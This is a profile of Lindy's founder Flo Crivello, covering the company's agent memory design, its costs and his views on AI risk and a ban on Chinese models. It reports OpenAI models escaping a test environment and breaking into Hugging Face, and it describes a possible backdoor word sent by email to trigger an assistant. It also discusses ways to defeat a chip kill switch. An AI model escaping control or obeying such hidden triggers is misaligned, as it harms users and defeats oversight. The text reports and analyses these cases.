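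Lindy then used the same method for long conversations. Once a conversation reaches about 200,000 tokens, the software has to shorten it, and agents normally keep only a summary. Lindy also puts the full conversation in a bucket that the agent can still consult. Each time the conversation fills up again, the new bucket contains the previous one. Nothing gets lost, but reaching something nine buckets back means going through nine agents in turn, which is slow and expensive.

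Lindy solved this by arranging the buckets as a tree, in which each one can lead to 100 others. One step from the top reaches 100 buckets, and two steps reach 10,000. At 200,000 tokens each, that puts 2 billion tokens within two calls to a model. Reaching the end of a chain of 10,000 buckets could take 10,000 calls. The software also has to rebalance the tree as it grows. Every rebuild costs money, so Lindy adapted a standard computer science method that rebuilds the tree less often by letting it become slightly uneven.

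Two billion tokens is about 400 times what a 20-person team brings with it, and the first level, at 20 million, would hold that team's history several times over. Larger companies that record all their meetings would need more of the space. The figure measures how much the agent can reach, not how often it finds the right information. At the top of a full tree, the agent has to choose between 100 branches of 20 million tokens each, using short summaries. If a summary leaves out a detail someone later asks about, the agent may well go down the wrong branch. Crivello says Teammate remembers "everything perfectly all the time", but he gives no test results. He says he hopes other companies copy the design, and that Lindy just hasn't had time to publish it.

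### Selling below cost

Teammate has a negative gross margin, meaning that running it for customers costs Lindy more than they pay. Crivello says these agents still cost more than a human employee, "but not for very long". Lindy had been subsidizing its users until its move to DeepSeek let it stop. It began subsidizing them again after people started giving Teammate much more complicated work than they had given the Assistant.

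Lindy's costs now depend heavily on caching. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for text that a model has recently processed, as long as the start of the prompt hasn't changed. About 85 percent of Lindy's input qualifies, so the average input token costs 23.5 percent of the full price. If a careless software change cut that share to 65 percent, the average would rise to 41.5 percent, so Lindy has alarms to detect such drops.

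Cheaper models may help less than they did in June. DeepSeek was still Lindy's default for everything in July, but Crivello said the company was reconsidering because Teammate needed a stronger model. The best Chinese models, such as Kimi K3, are not much cheaper than Claude. Switching to a major new model also costs Lindy about $10,000, because each one responds to prompts differently and software has to rewrite Lindy's prompts and test them on its collection of sample tasks.

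Lindy also competes with Anthropic, formerly its main supplier, which sells its own agent for Slack, Claude Tag. The Cognitive Revolution presents Teammate as a direct rival to Claude Tag. Crivello complains that the big labs sell subscriptions to their own products at a heavy discount, while companies like his pay the full rate for the same models. Lindy can offer any model, including cheap ones, but some customers insist on Claude even when he tells them that DeepSeek scores the same. If Anthropic can match Teammate's memory, Lindy's only apparent advantage would be its willingness to use models from Anthropic's competitors.

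Most of the money for the subsidy comes from Teamflow's investors. Crivello confirmed in 2025 that the company had raised a total of $52 million, all but about $2 million of it as Teamflow, so any database that lists around $50 million of new money for Lindy is counting Teamflow's funding rounds.

The size of the losses is unclear. In July 2026 Crivello said that Lindy's total spending on models, including customers' use, was "many times payroll" and had been for a very long time. That is hard to reconcile with the 90 percent saving a few weeks earlier on a bill he had described only as larger than payroll. Teammate may have already used up the saving, but it seems more likely that he was speaking loosely.

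### Running the company

Crivello was still founder and chief executive at the end of August 2026, when Drope (2026) credited him as the reviewer of *What is an AI Teammate?*, a guide on Lindy's blog. The company advertises that more than 5,000 teams use its product. Crivello counted 35 employees and a few contractors in July 2025, while reports from the summer of 2026 put the number of employees at 25 or a little more. He says headcount has been flat for a while and that he no longer fills some jobs he once would have.

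Much of his work is deciding what to build and what to throw away, and he spends a lot of time talking to customers. In 2024 he said he often skipped meetings and sent his Lindy instead, then spent five minutes asking it what had happened. It also coached him after the calls he did attend. He had told it to check whether he had been unnecessarily confrontational, which he said he has to watch for because he is French. Some of the job is less automated. The day before his SaaS Club interview, somebody reported at 8 a.m. that an important business number had collapsed. He gathered everyone in a room, sent one person to study the data and had others start changing the sign-up process in the meantime, but the report turned out to be a false alarm.

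By July 2026, Teammate's conversations with the staff made up about half the messages in the company's Slack. The number of code changes per week and their average length had both tripled in three months, and agents were doing nearly all the code review. These numbers measure how much code the company produces, not how much the product improves, though Crivello says big ideas can now go live within two hours.

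His favorite example is a more modest one, cutting the cost of Lindy's automated testing. All the new code had made the testing so expensive that he called the cost insulting, and engineers spent two weeks trying to reduce it before he thought of asking Teammate. Its first suggestion was no good because it didn't account for the engineers' constraints. After they explained those, they and Teammate found a solution that worked. Teammate now adjusts the system by itself and sends the engineers a daily chart showing the cost going down.

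## Warning about AI risk while selling AI agents

### A kill switch in every chip

In an essay from his Uber years, Crivello argued that AI could improve itself explosively. By November 2023, as the first version of Lindy was launching, he was warning that this might cause human extinction. He explained why in The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy AI Founder Flo Crivello on Biden's Executive Order and AI Safety*, an interview from the week President Biden signed his order on AI. Crivello told the host, Nathan Labenz, that he wanted AI to be regulated, even though he opposed regulation almost everywhere else and expected politicians to get 90 percent of AI regulation wrong.

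Biden's order required companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and to share their safety test results. Crivello was pleasantly surprised, because he had feared that elderly politicians would demand a report from anyone who installed Microsoft Office. But he thought researchers would find ways around a fixed threshold, and that reporting requirements wouldn't make a superintelligent AI safe. Around the same time, the host of the Infinite Curiosity Pod episode *Evolution of intelligence, Digital life, AGI* asked him what the order got right and wrong, and he said he didn't know it well enough to answer. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

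Crivello wanted a kill switch for advanced AI chips. Each chip would contain a cheap receiver, like the GPS chip in a phone, and a central authority could shut them all down by satellite if an AI got out of control. He preferred to regulate chips because only a few companies can make them, whereas any kid in a garage can build an application. He compared regulating applications instead to letting people buy all the enriched uranium they want and asking them not to make bombs.

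He admitted that a superintelligent AI might hack the switch first. The shutdown could also fail without any hacking, because GPS signals barely reach indoors and anyone who wanted to ignore it could shield the building. A chip that stopped working unless it kept receiving permission would be harder to defeat.

Crivello thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was more likely than not to arrive within two to eight years. The term usually means AI about as capable as a person at nearly everything, but he used it to mean AI good enough at research, programming or chip design to help improve itself. He expected things to go well, but thought even a 10 percent chance of everyone dying was worth a lot of worry. He was also fairly optimistic about the politics, because there were only a few players and they would have to deal with each other repeatedly. He said game theory gives such players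 good reasons to cooperate, and he thought this applied to China too.

### Time to freak out

Crivello was less cheerful when he returned to The Cognitive Revolution podcast in June 2024 for the episode *Feeling the AGI with Flo Crivello*. He said that anyone who understood what was going on should freak out. He had been reading *Situational Awareness*, an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI. The essay argues that AGI is near, that superintelligence will probably follow soon after, and that the United States and China are likely to race for it.

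He had changed his mind about two things. He now thought that if AGI didn't arrive by about 2030, it probably wouldn't arrive by 2040 either, because much of the recent progress came from gains that can happen only once. For example, companies can't keep multiplying what they spend on training once a single run costs a trillion dollars. He also now expected superintelligence to arrive one to four years after AGI, because AGI could automate AI research.

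Much of the conversation was about misuse. Crivello borrowed an argument from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the world has been safer than it looks because few people are both murderous and highly capable. AI could give everyone that capability. He imagined hackers taking down the power grid and the banks, then doing it again each time engineers restored them. Defenders would have AI too, but he didn't expect Bank of America to adopt it as fast as hackers in Russia would.

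He therefore wanted companies to stop releasing open-weight models. Nobody knows everything a new model can do, and if someone discovers a dangerous ability six months later, the developer can't take the model back. He said that if he were to chain himself to a company's gate, it would be Meta's. Labenz pointed out that outside safety researchers need reasonably advanced models to study. Crivello replied that the scientists of the Manhattan Project had managed to work with secrets. He wanted a project on that scale for alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and suggested making companies spend as much on alignment as on training. He expected none of this to happen until after a "9/11 of AI".

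Crivello overstated how much experts agreed about AI risk. He said they had reached a consensus and that all of the three to five most cited were raising the alarm. At the time, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, was publicly dismissing such fears.

### SB 1047 and Marc Andreessen

California's legislature was then debating SB 1047, a bill for developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or enabling mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Labenz didn't think this was a huge thing to ask. Crivello said the debate was exactly the conversation people needed to have, whatever they thought of the specifics.

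The bill passed in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. One of his objections was that it regulated AI systems based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. California later adopted a milder law, SB 53. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes it and New York's similar RAISE Act as mainly requiring the biggest companies to publish safety policies and not to retaliate against whistleblowers.

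In November 2024, Crivello told Latent Space that he had come out in support of SB 1047 "a year and a half ago", or around May 2023. But Senator Scott Wiener only introduced the bill in February 2024, so Crivello probably confused his support for it with earlier posts about AI risk in general. There is little doubt that he backed the bill, because Swyx remembered him as one of the few people who had.

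Marc Andreessen, the investor who had helped build Crivello's Twitter following, blocked him, by Crivello's account over his views on AI safety. It hurt because Crivello looked up to Andreessen. In 2023 Crivello had defended Andreessen's instincts, saying that someone who had spent years watching regulators and cartels stifle good things would naturally think it was happening again.

Crivello told Latent Space that he speaks up about AI risk because someone who won't state an unpopular opinion when the stakes are low is unlikely to do so when they are high. He said people at dinners in France like to claim they would have resisted the Nazis, although 95 percent of the country didn't. He made clear that he wasn't equating an argument on Twitter with the Occupation. Swyx objected that he couldn't believe both that AGI was close and that the stakes were low. Crivello answered that the stakes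 of AI safety "couldn't be higher", and that he had meant the stakes of speaking up, which are low for a founder because he has no boss to fire him.

### Building what he fears

Alessio, Swyx's co-host, then asked the obvious question. If Crivello is worried about AI safety, why is he building AI?

Crivello put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 10 percent, though he said he couldn't really quantify it. He described the other 90 percent as "pure utopia", without disease or scarcity, and thought it would be silly to turn that down because of the risk. He also said that the danger lay in the underlying models and that he struggled to see how Lindy itself would cause a catastrophe, though he knew this was a very self-serving thing to say.

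The argument from benefits justifies too much, because OpenAI could use it just as well. It also leaves out the outcomes between utopia and catastrophe, including the "civilizational disruption" that Crivello had predicted a year earlier would happen even if things went well.

His distinction between models and products was fairly convincing when he made it. In late 2024, Lindy kept its agents on fixed workflows, and an agent that searches help articles and drafts a reply doesn't threaten human survival. Closing the company would have made almost no difference to the labs.

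But his earlier statements undermine the distinction. In 2023 he called GPT-4 the most critical component of AGI and said the rest was engineering outside the model. In June 2024 he told Labenz that Lindy did that kind of engineering, such as memory, planning and checking, and that it made GPT-3 roughly as capable as GPT-4 and GPT-4 roughly as capable as GPT-5. He may have been exaggerating to promote his product. If he wasn't, companies like Lindy make a model about a generation more capable, and some of the danger must come from them.

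The agents have also become much more independent since then, with their own computers and access to a company's whole Slack history. Teammate's approval step is a safeguard as long as the person reads what they are approving. But Crivello always aimed to make such approval less necessary. He told Infinite Curiosity Pod in 2023 that he expected thousands of AI employees to run entire companies autonomously.

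Crivello has a harder time explaining away the demand Lindy creates for stronger models. Labenz acknowledged in 2024 that people who adopt AI eventually reach the limits of current models, which encourages the labs to build stronger ones. Lindy reached those limits within weeks in 2026, when it launched Teammate and found that DeepSeek might not be strong enough to run it. Crivello had described the temptation to Labenz by asking him to imagine a pile of laundry detergent that produces gold, and produces it faster as the pile grows, but blows up the Earth at some unknown size. There is always a reason to add a little more. Anthropic was Lindy's largest expense until June 2026. Lindy's purchases are a tiny part of the market, but thousands of similar customers help pay for the next training run.

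### "We have AGI"

In the July 2026 interview about Teammate, Crivello told Labenz, "We have AGI", and said that the takeoff toward superintelligence had begun and nobody had figured out alignment. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Crivello called this the most concerning incident so far and said that some of his friends at the labs were panicking.

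If Crivello is right that AGI has arrived, it came less than three years after he gave it better than even odds of arriving in two to eight years. His more specific forecasts were less accurate. He expected GPT-5 by the end of 2024, but OpenAI released it in August 2025. He was also using "AGI" loosely. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he thinks the term no longer means anything, because models are superhuman in many ways but still make silly mistakes that people have to catch. Such models fit his 2023 definition, which only required a system to help improve AI, better than they fit the usual one.

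The break-in is also relevant to his defense of Lindy. The skill and the bad judgment came from OpenAI's models, as he would have predicted. But the models could attack a real company only because they were running as agents, with the tools and the freedom to use them that agent companies add to models.

### The case for a ban

Crivello had recently published a blog post arguing that the United States should ban frontier models from China, although Lindy was running on one. He says people, including famous venture capitalists, called him a "retard" 50 times in response, while other well-known people messaged him privately in support.

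The idea had some chance of becoming policy. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on July 20 that the administration was showing signs it might ban the leading Chinese models. Crivello says his position matches Anthropic's and that he has timestamps to prove he tweeted it first. According to Just Security, Anthropic seems to want to target Chinese models while sparing open models in general.

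Crivello had also softened his view of open models. Two years after calling their release insane, he said "God bless open source" and that he was undecided on whether it increased the risk of extinction. This is his biggest change of mind on AI policy, and it came after his company had started to depend on an open model. Something other than that dependence may have persuaded him, but he didn't give Labenz a reason.

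Crivello's case against the Chinese models begins with distillation, training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply. He estimates that an American lab spends billions of dollars turning human data into a model, which a Chinese lab can then copy for hundreds of millions at most. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fudan University, 2026).

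Labenz had little sympathy for the American labs. They had built their models from the writing of people everywhere, presumably including China, without asking, and he didn't see why Anthropic's consent should be the one that mattered. Anthropic also refuses to sell Claude in China. He thought the company could try to block the copying but shouldn't expect the government to help. The analyst Ben Thompson would go further, according to Willison (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, and have the law bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies.

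Crivello answered that human data is available to every lab, so using it gives nobody an unfair advantage. He compared distillation to copying drugs, arguing that without patents, medicines would be very cheap but nobody would develop new ones. He is right about the incentive, but a patent expires after about 20 years and its owner has to publish the invention. A ban on distillation would protect the labs without requiring them to give anything in return.

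He also objects to the models' censorship. When he asks his own product what happened in Tiananmen Square, it says it can't talk about that. He considers these models the greatest instrument of foreign propaganda ever on American soil, and cites the TikTok law as a precedent for acting against them. Labenz didn't really answer this point. Having American companies host the models doesn't remove the censorship, because it is part of the trained model. The harm to Lindy's customers is probably small, since Crivello concedes that they rarely ask about Tiananmen. His better point is that the model may have other biases that are harder to notice.

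The third argument is that Chinese models can act as agents, carrying out tasks as well as producing text, and Crivello doesn't want the Chinese Communist Party running "chunks of the American economy". Labenz replied that most American companies get the models through American hosts, so China can't switch them off. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026) adds that even major American companies choose Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet. In July, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to work out how OpenAI's agents had broken in, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

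The model could still have a hidden backdoor. Crivello imagines a secret word, known only to the Party, that makes the model do whatever the speaker wants. Labenz is optimistic that researchers who study the insides of models could find one, but Crivello says they can't yet do so reliably. An assistant like Lindy would be unusually exposed because it reads incoming email, so anyone who knew the word could send it in a message.

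Crivello's last argument is that America should protect its own AI companies for national security, even if the Chinese models are simply better. Labenz said that the leading American labs were doing fine, and Crivello agreed that this was his weakest point. It is weaker than he allowed, because a ban would hurt other American companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* that nearly 200 startups warned that a ban would kill hundreds of such companies and hand the market to Anthropic. According to Just Security, 179 AI companies signed a letter against restricting Chinese open-weight models, and were later joined by OpenAI and Google, two of the companies Crivello wants to protect.

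Labenz's own strongest objection was that the United States may need China to agree to slow down if AI becomes too dangerous, and a ban would make that agreement harder to reach while doing little damage to China. Crivello replied that countries with vicious disagreements still make deals when it suits them. Labenz worried that pride might get in the way. He mentioned a picture of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, not holding hands, and said he feared it might end up on humanity's tombstone.

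None of Crivello's four arguments is about extinction, his larger fear, and the ban could well make it more likely. He told Labenz that distillation slows AI progress by taking money from the companies at the frontier, and that many "doomers" he knows support open source for that reason. By the same reasoning, a ban would speed up progress at the frontier, when he says takeoff has begun and alignment is unsolved. Labenz saw the implication and said that if he wanted slower progress, he might have to accept some unfairness to the American labs. Crivello agreed that AI was breaking everyone's old political models, then repeated that he wanted a sweeping ban.

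### Insurance, audits or an "FAA for AI"

Labenz suggested that companies selling AI services should have to carry insurance. Lindy might pay a higher premium to run on DeepSeek than on Claude, because DeepSeek's risks are less well understood. The higher premium would offset some of DeepSeek's price advantage but still let Lindy use it. Audits of the models' inner workings would help insurers set the premiums. Insurers might struggle to cover a backdoor, though, because it could affect every customer on the same day.

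Crivello said he "would be down", but asked who would do the work. Somebody would have to inspect the Chinese models and retrain them to remove censorship and hidden behavior. Everyone would benefit, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. War on the Rocks similarly notes that no regulatory framework assigns responsibility for fixing a compromised model.

He therefore proposed an "FAA for AI", after the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The agency would test retrained Chinese models, approve those it considered safe and keep the rest out. Crivello was willing to exempt models from the ban if they had passed inspection. Labenz interpreted this generously in his introduction for The Cognitive Revolution, writing that Crivello was open to an insurance requirement instead of a ban.

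The agency would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a model that an American startup has improved or that an American company runs on its own servers. Lindy's DeepSeek already runs in the United States, so Crivello's company would be one of the first cases.

### A coordination problem

Crivello says he is arguing against his own interests, since Lindy depends on these cheap models. He explains his use of them as a coordination problem. If only Lindy gave them up, its costs would be much higher than its competitors', and the models would still be just as widely available. A government ban would raise its competitors' costs too. He can therefore want a ban and still use DeepSeek until there is one.

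In 2024 Crivello excused OpenAI for not giving its safety team the computing power it had promised, arguing that companies in such a race can't regulate themselves and need someone outside to force them. He asks for the same thing in Lindy's case.

But in a coordination problem, everyone normally prefers a different outcome that nobody can reach alone. Many of the startups in Lindy's position say they want to keep the Chinese models, so they don't share Crivello's problem, and his proposal would impose his preference on them. A ban would also affect them unequally. Lindy has millions left over from Teamflow to help it absorb higher costs, while a startup with six months of cash might not survive them.
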